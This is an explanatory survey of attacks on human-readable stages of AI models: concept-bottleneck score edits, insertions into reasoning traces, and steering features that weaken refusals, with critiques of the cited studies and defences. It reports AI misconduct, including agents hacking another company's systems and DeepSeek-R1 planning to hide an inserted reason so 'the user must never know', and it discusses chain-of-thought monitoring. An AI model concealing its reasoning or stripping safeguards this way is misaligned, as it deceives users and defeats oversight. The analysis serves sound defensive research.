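# Attacks on the human-readable concepts, reasoning traces and steerable features of AI models

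## What these representations are and who can change them

An intermediate representation is anything an AI model computes between its input and its output. Most intermediate representations are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. But some models have a legible stage, meaning one that people can read: a set of named concepts, a passage of written reasoning, or an internal quantity that researchers have matched to an idea and can turn up or down. Designers want legible stages so that they can check what a model is doing and correct it. But if a user such as a doctor can correct a stage, somebody else can falsify it. When that happens, it matters whether the legibility helped the attacker or whether any access to the model's internals would have worked as well.

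### Three legible stages

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores named concepts and then classifies the input from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained one to distinguish 200 species of bird. The first part of the model scores 112 attributes of wing colour, beak shape and other features from a photograph. One score might be for "curved beak", for example. The second part predicts the species using only the scores, without access to the photograph.

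This design is attractive because experts can correct the model's concepts. A birdwatcher who cannot name a species can often see that its wing is red, and if she overrules the model's score for wing colour, the species it names may change too. Koh and colleagues used the same design to grade arthritis from knee x-rays. When they replaced two of the model's ten clinical concepts with the recorded correct values, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The corrections came from the dataset's own annotations, so the test only simulated an expert's input. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a newer design that classifies images from a caption. Adding a single correct concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. One small edit can change the result substantially, and there is no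 obvious reason why a malicious edit could not do the same.

The second kind of legible stage is a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a language model writes to itself before answering. Each piece of text the model produces depends on the text before it, so the trace can shape the answer. The main attraction of traces is that a person or a second model can read them for signs of misconduct. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its trace monitor would probably have caught the agents had it been running. That safeguard may be weakening. OpenAI reported a substantial drop in how well observers can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and Google DeepMind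 calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. No developer has confirmed that a frontier model reasons in numbers instead of words.

Researchers find the third kind of stage inside a finished model rather than designing it. A language model might, for example, have a feature for Brazil, a pattern of internal activity that grows strong when the text concerns São Paulo or the Amazon. If someone turns the pattern up by hand, the model's answers drift towards Brazil whatever the question was. In one documented case, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It kept a public demonstration built on that feature, *Golden Gate Claude*, online for 24 hours. Engineers value such features for debugging. If turning one up has the effect they would expect from its name,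 they have some evidence that the name is right. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, add that controls of this kind can give people without training a feel for what goes on inside a model.

### Activations, layers and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the resulting list to the next layer. These lists are the model's activations. The model computes new activations for every input, but the weights in the sums stay fixed after training.

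Two numbers fix a point on a map. In the same way, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the several thousand activations in a layer fix a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. A direction in that space is a list of the same length that specifies how much to change each activation. Adding it to the activations moves the point. A single weighted sum of the activations measures how far the point already lies along the direction.

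The early evidence that concepts correspond to directions came from the lists of numbers that language models had learned for single words. The step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", which suggests that one shift turns male words into female ones. A plausible mechanical explanation is that each layer computes weighted sums anyway, so it can easily pick up information that the previous layer stored along a direction.

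The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it is only partly true. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects cases on both sides. Researchers have found a direction for the relation between a country and its capital, but in two models they looked for one between companies and their chief executives, a relation that appears less often in text, and found none. Days of the week lie on a circle rather than along a single direction.

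Even where a direction exists, it may not match the concept a person would have looked for first. One of the survey's examples is a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. A weighted sum of its activations could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the task was to tell the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's, because the network represented the board in those terms.

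One way to find a direction is to record the activations on two contrasting sets of texts, such as honest and dishonest ones, and take the difference. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. People or other models then inspect the texts that activate an entry and name it. In this field, a feature is a direction that someone has matched to a concept by a method like these. A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. The refusal direction is one that strongly affects whether the model declines a request.

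The name attached to a score or a direction can be wrong or incomplete. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that, on the bird benchmark, classifiers given each photograph's true attribute labels identify the right species only about 37% of the time, while published bottleneck models typically score above 70%. The extra accuracy must come from something other than the concepts as a human would judge them. Models can encode additional information in the exact values of the scores, which is called concept leakage. Written reasoning has a similar weakness. In tests on school mathematics, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, more so on harder problems. Models with swapped traces kept much of their accuracy until the problems became large. An attacker who edits the "curved beak" concept or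 rewrites a line of reasoning may therefore change something other than what the words suggest, or have no meaningful effect.

### Reading and writing

Read access is the ability to see an intermediate representation, and write access is the ability to change it. Wehner and colleagues organize their account of the field around much the same division, between identifying how a model represents a concept and then controlling that representation.

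Reading a model's representations and changing them are separate abilities, and a person can have one without the other. A user who can watch a chatbot's reasoning usually can't alter it. Koh and colleagues make a related point about ordinary classifiers, which have no bottleneck. A researcher can often recover a concept such as "narrow joint space" from the activations, but it is unclear how to change that concept without changing anything else. A person can also change a model's behavior by adding random numbers to its activations, without understanding what the activations represent.

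Write access also comes in degrees. Anyone who sends a model a photograph has indirect write access to its concept scores, since the model computes them from the photograph, but an attacker has to find an input that produces the scores he wants. Someone who can type a new value into the "curved beak" field has direct access and doesn't need to search for such an input. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) uses this distinction to sort attacks on concept models into those that disturb the input and those that disturb the concepts themselves.

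Tamper resistance is how well a system prevents, withstands or reveals unauthorised changes to its intermediate representations. A system can do one of these without the others. For example, a model might be easy to alter but behave as it did before, or its behaviour might change but leave clear evidence of tampering.

### Six positions for an attacker

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attackers by what they control, such as a model's training data, the queries it receives, or its parameters. Six attacker positions matter for attacks on a model's human-readable stages.

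- An attacker can work through the input, by altering the photograph or the question. This takes no special privileges, and all the write access it gives is indirect.
- He can plant text that the model will take in while doing somebody else's work: a web page, a document, the reply from another program. NIST calls this resource control. It works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.
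- He can alter training data, for example by changing concept labels or steps in worked examples of reasoning. The damage is then part of the model before anyone uses it.
- He can tamper with a component that others download. People share ready-made steering vectors and the text collections from which to compute them, and *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes how a contributor could poison such a collection so that a vector meant to control formatting also weakens a model's safeguards.
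- He can use a service that offers editing. The provider runs the model and keeps the weights, while customers turn features up and down over the internet.
- He can possess the weights, as anyone can with a model whose developer has published them.

The last two, using an editing service and possessing the model's parameters, are easy to confuse because both allow direct changes to activations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), which concerns outside testers rather than attackers, describes a useful intermediate category. It uses "de facto white-box" access for people who can run arbitrary processes on a system but can't copy its parameters. An editing service offers a narrow version of that access, and its provider can log requests, limit them or close an account. The provider has no such control over someone who possesses the parameters. *Expanding External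 Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes activations, gradients (which show how a small change in any number would affect the result) and retraining in full access. Someone who can retrain a model can remove its refusals, so an attack on a legible stage adds less to what they could already do.

NIST's lists have no separate entry for someone who changes a model's activations while it runs but not its parameters. The closest category, model control, concerns the parameters.

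### The opaque baseline

Suppose someone turns up the Brazil feature, and a model that had refused 100 dangerous requests now answers five of them. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that the study judged to have achieved the attacker's goal, is 5%. This rate, however high, cannot show that the feature's readability helped the attacker, because it does not measure how well an unreadable way of steering the model would have worked.

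The remedy is to compare the attack with an opaque baseline, which is the same kind of attack aimed at something without human meaning. For the Brazil feature, the baseline is to push the same model equally hard in a random direction. For a reasoning trace, it could be to replace a sentence with meaningless text of equal length, and for the bird classifier, to disturb unnamed numbers in an ordinary network instead of the score for "curved beak". If the attack on the legible stage does no better than its baseline, the attacker benefited from write access but not from the label.

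Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, ran this comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Without interference, the model complied with none of 100 harmful requests. Random directions and named features each raised compliance to 4.6% on average. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers applied the random directions at the model's middle layer, where such pushes work best, and the features at a later one. In a smaller test that used a single request and the same layer and strength for both, named features raised compliance by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random directions. The results suggest that write access is probably the main cause, though the features may add some effect.

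Steering strength matters for the same reason. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) argues that comparing a feature with an arbitrary alternative, or at an unmatched default strength, proves little. The definition of success matters too. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random feature brought refusals close to zero on both harmless and harmful requests, which the paper interprets as indiscriminate disruption. A study that counted every missing refusal as a success would score this as a highly effective attack. Korznikov and colleagues counted incoherent replies as safe, and their random directions scored far lower.

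These are instances of a wider problem with comparing success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons are sound only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and the reported rates measure them accurately. To illustrate a failure of the first condition, they note that no one would call a new treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Studies of attacks do something similar when they compare a success rate that counts the best of many attempts with one that counts a single try.

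If steering along a labeled feature worked better than steering along a random direction, that would not show whether the label helped. A sparse autoencoder finds directions that the model tends to use, and pushing along those may work better whether or not anyone has named them. Isolating the label's effect would require comparing an attacker who chooses features by name with one who chooses from the same features without seeing the names. The labels might reduce effort more than they raise the success rate, if reading them let the first attacker find in a few tries what took the second a thousand.

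## Changing the concept scores of an image classifier

Concept bottleneck models are useful for testing whether a label helps an attacker, because their readable stage is small and the calculation after it is often simple enough to do by hand. In Koh and colleagues' notation, g turns a photograph x into concept scores and f turns those scores into an answer, so the whole model is f(g(x)). A developer can convert almost any image network to this form by resizing one layer to hold one number per concept, then training the network with a penalty for each number that disagrees with its annotated concept.

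### How an expert corrects a score

To correct a concept, the user overwrites its score and the program runs f again. For the knee x-rays this is a plain substitution.

Correcting concepts is more awkward in the bird model, because in most versions f reads raw scores with no upper or lower limit, so no particular number means "the wing is red". Koh and colleagues set the score to its 95th percentile in the training data if the concept was present and its 5th percentile if it was absent. They also corrected related concepts together, since someone who can see that a wing is red also knows that it isn't black. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of concepts, partly because they picked the groups at random. They describe the results as optimistic because their simulated expert never makes a mistake and the annotations give all birds of a species the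 same attributes.

How much a correction helps depends on how the developer trains the two functions. In independent training, f learns from the true concept annotations. In sequential training, f learns from the scores that g produces, including its errors. Joint training adjusts both functions at once, so the scores can stop matching their stated meanings when that improves the final answer. On the bird task, joint training had an error of 19.9%, compared with about 24% for the other two methods and 17.5% for an ordinary classifier. But the independently trained model gained the most from corrections.

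Even before anyone adds a defence, concept models differ in how well they respond to an expert's corrections. Some barely improve, and some get worse. When Koh and colleagues trained an x-ray model jointly and put too little weight on the concepts, supplying the true values made its grades slightly worse. Corrections also helped less when f was a single linear layer instead of a three-layer network, although the two versions were about equally accurate before correction. The researchers could not explain why. Sinha and Zhang cite later experiments in which correcting some sets of concepts easily fixed wrong answers, while correcting others did not.

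An attacker with access to the score field can use the same mechanism as the expert. One who controls only the photograph has less precise control, because pixel changes that falsify one score will usually disturb others too. (A third route, planting triggers in concept labels, goes through the training data.)

### The smallest edit that changes the answer

Suppose f is linear. Each class k then has a constant b_k and a list of weights w_k, one for each concept. The total for class k is w_k · c + b_k, where c is the list of concept scores and w_k · c is the sum of each weight times its matching score. The model picks the class with the highest total.

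Let y be the class that the model currently picks and t the one that the attacker prefers. The margin m is the lead of y over t:

m = (w_y − w_t) · c + (b_y − b_t)

If the attacker adds a list of changes δ to the scores, the lead shrinks by (w_t − w_y) · δ, and he needs that amount to reach m. Among all changes of a given length, the product is largest when δ points in the same direction as w_t − w_y. In that case the product is just one length times the other. Writing ‖v‖ for the length of a list v, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the shortest sufficient change is:

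‖δ‖ = m / ‖w_t − w_y‖, with δ = m (w_t − w_y) / ‖w_t − w_y‖²

This change produces an exact tie, so pushing slightly further makes the classifier choose the attacker's class. If the attacker will accept any wrong class, he repeats the calculation for each one and uses the smallest change.

A toy classifier has three concepts, "red wings", "curved beak" and "long tail", which g has scored at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. Species Y has weights (2, −1, 0.5), species T has weights (−1, 1, 0.5), and there are no constants. The total for Y is 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.9 and the total for T is −0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = −0.4, so the margin is 2.3. The difference between the weights is (−3, 2, 0), which has length √13, or about 3.61. The shortest change that makes the totals equal therefore has length 2.3 / 3.61, or about 0.64. This change is roughly (−0.53, 0.35, 0). It lowers "red wings" to 0.37 and raises "curved beak"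 to 0.55, which brings both totals to 0.48. "Long tail" stays at 0.6 because its weight is the same for both species.

A person would rarely make that edit, because experts tend to change one concept at a time and mark it as fully present or absent. Setting only "red wings" to 0 makes T win by 0.5 to 0.1, but setting only "curved beak" to 1 leaves Y ahead by 1.1 to 0.4. If f accepted unlimited scores, as in the usual bird model, an attacker could enter 1.4 for "curved beak" and T would win. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 prevents this. Koh and colleagues tried this limit on a jointly trained bird model, for reasons unrelated to security. The model's error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but corrections worked better.

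The derivation doesn't use the concepts' names, so it applies to the inputs to any linear classifier, including the last layer of an ordinary network. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the best edit without knowing what the concepts mean. The names should help an attacker who doesn't have the weights, because he can guess from a concept's name which species it affects. For example, he can guess that changing "red wings" will matter for a red-winged species.

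### False concepts beside a correct answer

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) presented the first systematic attack on these models in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. They searched for small pixel changes that would falsify the concept scores without changing the species or disease grade the model predicted. A doctor might then see a correct arthritis grade next to a report of large bone spurs that don't exist, and prescribe treatment for them.

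The attack could erase concepts that were present, introduce absent ones, or do both. The researchers tried it on 500 test images from each of three collections: the birds, the knee x-rays and a set of handwritten digits with simple concepts such as "contains a curved line". They skipped images that the model already got wrong. On jointly trained models, the attack erased 67% of the targeted concepts in the digits, 66% in the birds and 62% in the x-rays. It was somewhat less effective on sequentially trained models, where it erased 44%, 56% and 54% respectively. Sinha and colleagues suspect that joint training ties concepts to accidental patterns in the data, which an attacker can then imitate by changing pixels. When they introduced concepts into bird photographs, the attack added a third as many false concepts as there were original ones, and 92% of the original concepts remained.

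For comparison, Sinha and colleagues ran a standard attack that did not use the concept scores on the same jointly trained model. It erased only 4%, 1% and 0% of the concepts. As expected, an attack aimed at the concepts erases far more of them than one aimed elsewhere, but this is little evidence about whether legibility makes scores easier to attack. Testing that would involve picking 112 unnamed numbers in an ordinary network and checking whether equally small pixel changes could shift them without changing the network's answer. Sinha and colleagues did not attack an ordinary classifier, so their results don't show whether named scores are easier to change than unnamed ones.

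This attack can hurt someone only because the concept scores have names that people can read, even if the names make the scores no easier to change. If an attacker changes an unnamed number and the diagnosis stays the same, he misleads nobody, because nobody reads that number.

In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) targets the answer itself, using the formula derived above. The model scores 312 attributes and distinguishes 15 bird species. Without a defence, the shortest change that flipped its answer averaged 0.46, less than half the range of a single concept. Sridhar argues that readable concepts make attacks easier for someone who knows the subject to design, and harder to notice because the false answer looks plausible. Both claims are reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test them, because the attack takes its direction from the classifier's weights and would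 work equally well if the 312 scores had no names.

Sridhar didn't attack an ordinary classifier for comparison either. This would have been easy, since the same network computes 512 unnamed numbers just before the concept layer, and one could train a linear classifier on those and calculate its shortest changes in the same way. The two layers use different scales, so a fair test would divide each result by the typical distance between two photographs in that layer. Without that comparison, the 0.46 result shows that a small edit can change the answer, but not that using interpretable concepts makes the classifier easier to attack.

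The study also describes its threat as altered pixels, but most of its measurements concern edits to scores. It connects the two with a bound. If g magnifies any pixel change by a factor of at most L, then moving the scores a distance D takes a pixel change of at least D / L. The bound is correct, but the guaranteed minimum may be tiny, because deep networks can magnify small changes enormously and Sridhar gives no value for L. Sridhar also states a stronger theorem, that a longer concept change always requires a correspondingly larger pixel change. This doesn't follow, because a network can be much more sensitive to pixels in one concept than in another, so a long move along the first may take a smaller pixel change than a short move along the second.

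### Attacks on concept models and ordinary classifiers

In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) attacked both concept models and an ordinary network by altering pixels to change the final label. The ordinary network had the same layers as the concept models, including the narrow layer they use for concepts, but its training did not tie that layer to named concepts. This makes it close to an ideal opaque baseline for attacks that alter the input image.

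On birds, the ordinary network was more accurate without an attack and under the weakest attacks. Under stronger attacks, the sequentially trained concept model was more accurate, by 10.7 percentage points at one of the stronger settings. The jointly trained concept model was less than 2 points better than the ordinary network at that setting. After the researchers retrained all the models on attacked photographs, a common defence, the order reversed and the ordinary network was about 9 points more accurate. Rasheed and colleagues say the concept models did better before retraining because the bottleneck filters out irrelevant detail. They suggest that the same restriction makes a concept model less able to adapt when it trains on attacks.

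A test by Koh and colleagues, which didn't involve an attacker, supports the idea of filtering. They pasted birds of each species onto that species' own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary classifier misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the jointly trained concept model 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so it appears against many backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

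The two kinds of model are harder to compare when the concepts themselves are changed, because an ordinary classifier has no score for "red wings" to edit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, instead edited concepts in an image generator that has its own concept layer. Flipping a concept there produces a new picture, which they gave to an ordinary ResNet-50 network and to a concept model built on the same network.

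With 15 bird concepts, flipping one at random changed the ordinary classifier's answer 42.7% of the time and the concept model's 45.0% of the time. Five flips changed the answer 77.7% and 80.1% of the time, the only difference on birds that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Not all of these changed answers are mistakes, because a bird with different wings and a different beak may look like another species. Both classifiers were given the same pictures, so the gap of two or three points is a fair estimate of how much the bottleneck increased the rate. On an easier set with ten categories such as cars and animals, small changes had almost no effect on either classifier, and ten flips changed about 6% of each one's answers.

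Random flips are a milder test than a search for the most damaging changes. When Zhang and colleagues ran such a search, the concept model held up better than the ordinary one against smooth changes to the generator's input, but worse against changes to its concepts. This is the best evidence that a readable bottleneck creates its own weakness. The study used generated pictures and added concept layers to networks that were already trained, so a model trained with concepts from the start may behave differently. The attack also changed the concept scores only indirectly, through the picture given to the classifier. None of these four studies compares direct edits to named scores with direct edits to an unnamed layer.

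What an attacker can do to a readable stage also depends on how that stage gets its meaning. Prototype networks explain a classification by displaying stored image patches that resemble parts of the new photograph. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) used full access to such a network to replace its stored bird patches with pieces of car photographs. The network still identified bird species with 85% accuracy, but displayed cars as its reasons. They discuss concept bottleneck models, which have no stored patches to swap, as a defence against this kind of manipulation.

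### A defence that could lock out the expert

Sridhar proposes a defence called SPECTRA, which adds a training term that rewards the model when the smallest edit that changes its answer is large. According to the paper's summary, SPECTRA raises the required change from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the original, but the paper's figures show that these two results come from different settings.

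| Weight on the defence | Accuracy | Reported change needed | Fewest concepts to reverse completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 | 1 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 | 4 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 | 205 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 | impossible |

The setting that costs about 2 points of accuracy reaches 14.30. The one that passes 4,200 costs more than 10 points.

The last column follows from the range of the scores. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so changing one concept adds at most 1 to the squared length of an edit. The longest possible edit reverses all 312 concepts from one extreme to the other and has a length of √312, or about 17.7. If a model needed a change of 4,250, no expert could correct it, even by rewriting every score. At 14.30, the setting that Sridhar recommends, the expert would have to change at least 205 of the 312 concepts, so a birdwatcher who corrected only the wing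 colour would still get the same wrong species.

Sridhar's second measure, attackability, suggests that the mean isn't high just because of a few extreme photographs. If it were, most of the others could still be easy to correct, and the high mean would matter less. Attackability is the mean of one divided by each photograph's shortest change, so a few enormous changes hardly affect it, while a modest number of short ones would keep it high. It fell from 2.196 without the defence to 0.070 at the recommended setting, and to zero at three decimal places when the reported change passed 4,200. In every row with enough digits to check, the reported change is also one divided by the attackability, up to rounding, so Sridhar probably calculated one from the other. If so, the reported change is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the short changes, and outliers can't explain its size.

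A more serious problem is that the large distances don't fit the accuracy figures. If the model calls one photograph a wren and another a crow, its answer must change somewhere on the straight line between their two lists of scores. The wren's shortest change and the crow's therefore can't add up to more than the length of that line, which is at most 17.7, but two changes of 14.30 would add up to 28.6. If even one correctly classified photograph had a true shortest change above 17.7, the model would give the same species for every possible list of scores. It would then be right about one time in 15 if the species were equally common, not 61.6% of the time.

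So the large figures can't be the shortest changes for a working linear classifier with scores from 0 to 1. A possible cause is the second of Sridhar's two formulas, which finds an edit that makes all the other species' totals equal and just below the target's, although the attacker only needs the target to come first. Such an edit can be far longer than necessary, and training that rewards its length could lengthen it without moving the nearest point at which the answer changes. The more direct evidence for SPECTRA is two albatross photographs in which altered pixels changed the undefended model's answer but not the defended model's. That is encouraging, but two chosen examples can't establish how well the defence works in general.

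Sridhar also reports no test of expert correction, so we don't know how well it works with the defence in place. A simple test would replace the model's wrong concept scores with the annotated values, with and without the defence, and compare the gains in accuracy. The defence probably reduces the gain. An expert who corrects a false "red wings" score and an attacker who falsifies a true one both change the score, and the size of the change doesn't show whether the new score is right. A defence that works by making the answer less sensitive to the scores will therefore weaken both the attack and the correction.

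Sinha and colleagues placed their defence earlier in the model. They trained the model on photographs altered to disturb the concepts as much as possible, so that g would learn to give the right scores anyway. In the better of two versions, the share of concepts that their attack could erase fell to 18% for the digits, 23% for the birds and 1% for the x-rays. But the model became considerably less accurate. Error in naming birds rose to 28%, from 19% for the ordinary jointly trained concept model, and the typical error in grading x-rays rose from 0.38 to 0.45. Because this training doesn't reward the model for ignoring its concept scores, an expert's edit should still change the answer, although the researchers didn't test that.

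Hardening g does nothing against someone who can edit the concept scores directly. His edit may be identical to a doctor's, so the software around the model has to protect the scores, for example with logins, a limit on how many scores one user can change, and a record of each edit that keeps the original score.

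## Editing a model's reasoning while it runs

Unlike the scores in a concept bottleneck, a reasoning trace doesn't fully determine the answer. The model still has the user's question as input when it writes its reply, and if someone edits the trace partway through, the model may correct the edit in the reasoning that follows. Whether an edit succeeds depends heavily on the task.

### How inserted text takes effect

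A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If x is the question, r the reasoning trace and a the answer, the model draws r from the distribution p(r | x) and then a from p(a | x, r). If someone replaces r with an edited trace r′, the model draws its answer from p(a | x, r′) instead. The trace doesn't record who wrote each part, so the model continues from an inserted sentence just as it would from one it had generated.

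Researchers first edited traces to find out whether models use them. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short, reworded and added mistakes to the reasoning of Claude models, and found that the models sometimes ignored it. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it takes the same position as the answer, and if inserting contrary reasoning changes the position of at least one of them. Designers face a dilemma. If a model's answers never depended on its trace, nobody could change them by editing the trace, but reading the trace would reveal little to a monitor.

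Anyone who runs an open model can edit its trace. Some hosted services also allow it: DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, the reference manual for the Chinese developer's service, lists a test feature that lets callers supply the start of the model's reasoning. There are legitimate reasons to want this. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, mention starting a model off with a stronger model's reasoning and removing steps that might lead to unsafe output. They also note that the most capable proprietary models don't accept supplied reasoning, so most of the evidence comes from open ones. (Outsiders without this access can still forge reasoning in a message or document, and some providers sign traces to detect changes.)

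### Leaving Einstein off the list

For *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 requests for lists of five items, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. These requests have no single correct answer, but each has one item that models almost always include, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models.

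For each question, the researchers collected 100 answers from each model without interference, 100 after inserting an extreme reason to leave the item out, and 100 after inserting a plausible one, for a total of 45,000 answers. The extreme reasons expressed hatred of humans. The plausible ones were mild, such as that Coca-Cola's marketing has links to unhealthy sugar consumption. The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing and counted how many replies disclosed the inserted reason.

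Without an edit, the expected item appeared in over 99% of every model's answers. After an edit, it appeared in 7% to 44%.

| Model | Item kept, extreme reason | Item kept, plausible reason | Disclosed, extreme reason | Disclosed, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

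The edits affected DeepSeek-R1 less than the other two models, but unevenly. With the extreme reason, the average share of its answers that kept the item fell by 73 percentage points and the median by 88. The item almost vanished on most questions, but a minority kept the average higher. For Qwen3-8B, an appendix gives the median fall with the plausible reason as 58 points, which looks wrong. It would mean that the item stayed in more than a third of answers on about half the questions, so the average would have to be at least 16%, not 13.9%. The fall is large either way.

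Hao and colleagues didn't use an opaque baseline. But meaningless text is very unlikely to remove Einstein in particular from most of the lists, so the content of the insertion must matter. It is less clear that the models were following the reasons they were given, because each insertion also contained a plain instruction to leave the item out, and Qwen3-235B complied about equally often whether the reason was hateful or mild. Inserting the instruction alone would have shown how much the reasons added.

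The trace may not be an especially powerful place to put such an instruction either. In a small comparison, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents and put the same hateful text about Abraham Lincoln in one of three places. Lincoln disappeared from the list every time, but the model accounted for his absence differently:

- With the text in the user's message, the model's reasoning treated the exclusion as the user's wish. When asked about it, the model replied that the user had told it to leave Lincoln out.
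- With the text in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, the reasoning attributed the exclusion to the private notes of "the assistant". The model told the user that it had chosen presidents by historical criteria.
- With the text in the trace, the reasoning called the exclusion "my own decision". The user again got an explanation about historical criteria.

Hao and colleagues conclude that only insertion into the reasoning trace makes a model treat the text as its own. But the inserted text was written in the first person and already described the decision as the model's own, so the model may have just repeated that description. The comparison also covers only one question and one model.

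### Concealment or lack of knowledge

A reply counted as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision. Another model judged the replies, and on a sample of 500 it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93.6% of the time. The models often gave a different reason instead of the inserted one, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

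The reported disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the question only when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 follow-ups, one for every edited trace. If they asked every time, 44% of DeepSeek-R1's conversations about plausible reasons concerned an omission that hadn't happened. Counting only real omissions, its disclosure rate could be as high as 63%, rather than 35%.

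The paper describes the models as concealing the influence, but a model can only conceal a reason that is still available to it. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documentation, unless the model has used a tool, the service drops the reasoning from earlier turns, even if the caller sends it back. A model questioned through such a service has its list but not the reasoning behind it, so any explanation it gives is a guess.

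In at least some of Hao and colleagues' conversations, the earlier reasoning was available to the model, since they print two in which DeepSeek-R1's new reasoning refers back to it. In one, the model recalled the hateful reason, planned a respectable substitute and added that "the user must never know". This is hard to explain as ignorance of the earlier reasoning. But a system message had told the model that its reasoning was private and that users couldn't see it without permission, so it may have been following instructions. Safety training discourages models from producing hateful text, which could also explain why they avoid repeating the extreme reasons.

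Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible reasons about four times as often as extreme ones. This could be selective honesty, but plausible reasons are also easier to guess. A model that had never seen the inserted text might still cite sugar as its reason for leaving out Coca-Cola, and the judge could count that as disclosure. Asking the same questions with the trace deleted would show how often this happens.

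Hao and colleagues also found that while Qwen3-8B explained itself, its activations correlated with a direction for sycophancy (up to 0.56) and, less strongly, with one for dishonesty (up to 0.41). They interpret this as a sign that non-disclosure is systematic. Without the same measurement for truthful explanations, though, the correlations might only reflect the polite tone that models use with people who question their answers.

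A model could also process an inserted sentence without detecting that someone else wrote it. Napa and colleagues tested whether four open models could detect edits to reasoning traces. Even when warned about possible edits, the models usually did only slightly better than chance, including when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. They were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's.

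An out-of-place step is easier to find than a deleted or reworded one. When Napa and colleagues told the models that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, the models located it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one set of exam questions. They were right about deleted or reworded steps only a few percent of the time. A sudden outburst of hatred in a trace about scientists is probably as conspicuous as an irrelevant step, at least to a model told to look for one.

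Whether a model detects inserted reasoning also depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted reasoning that favoured the option a model normally rejects, using harmless choices such as independent or blockbuster video games. They couldn't edit the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5, so they imitated it in the visible reply. When asked whether any of its earlier text had come from elsewhere, the model identified the insertion in about 35% of cases and raised no false alarms. Under the most favourable questioning, the detection rate rose to 95%.

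Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 49% of these cases, and in about half of those it did not identify the insertion when asked. In other conversations, where the researchers only asked models to continue, the models almost never mentioned replaced text. A model that doesn't mention an edit may therefore have either resisted it or followed it. Hao and colleagues' results are good evidence that users can't rely on a model to report an edit, but much weaker evidence about why it doesn't.

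### Edits that models correct

Edits are less effective when the model can work out the answer to the question. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested nine open models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. They altered each trace at five points and had the model continue eight times from each edit. They counted the model as robust if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

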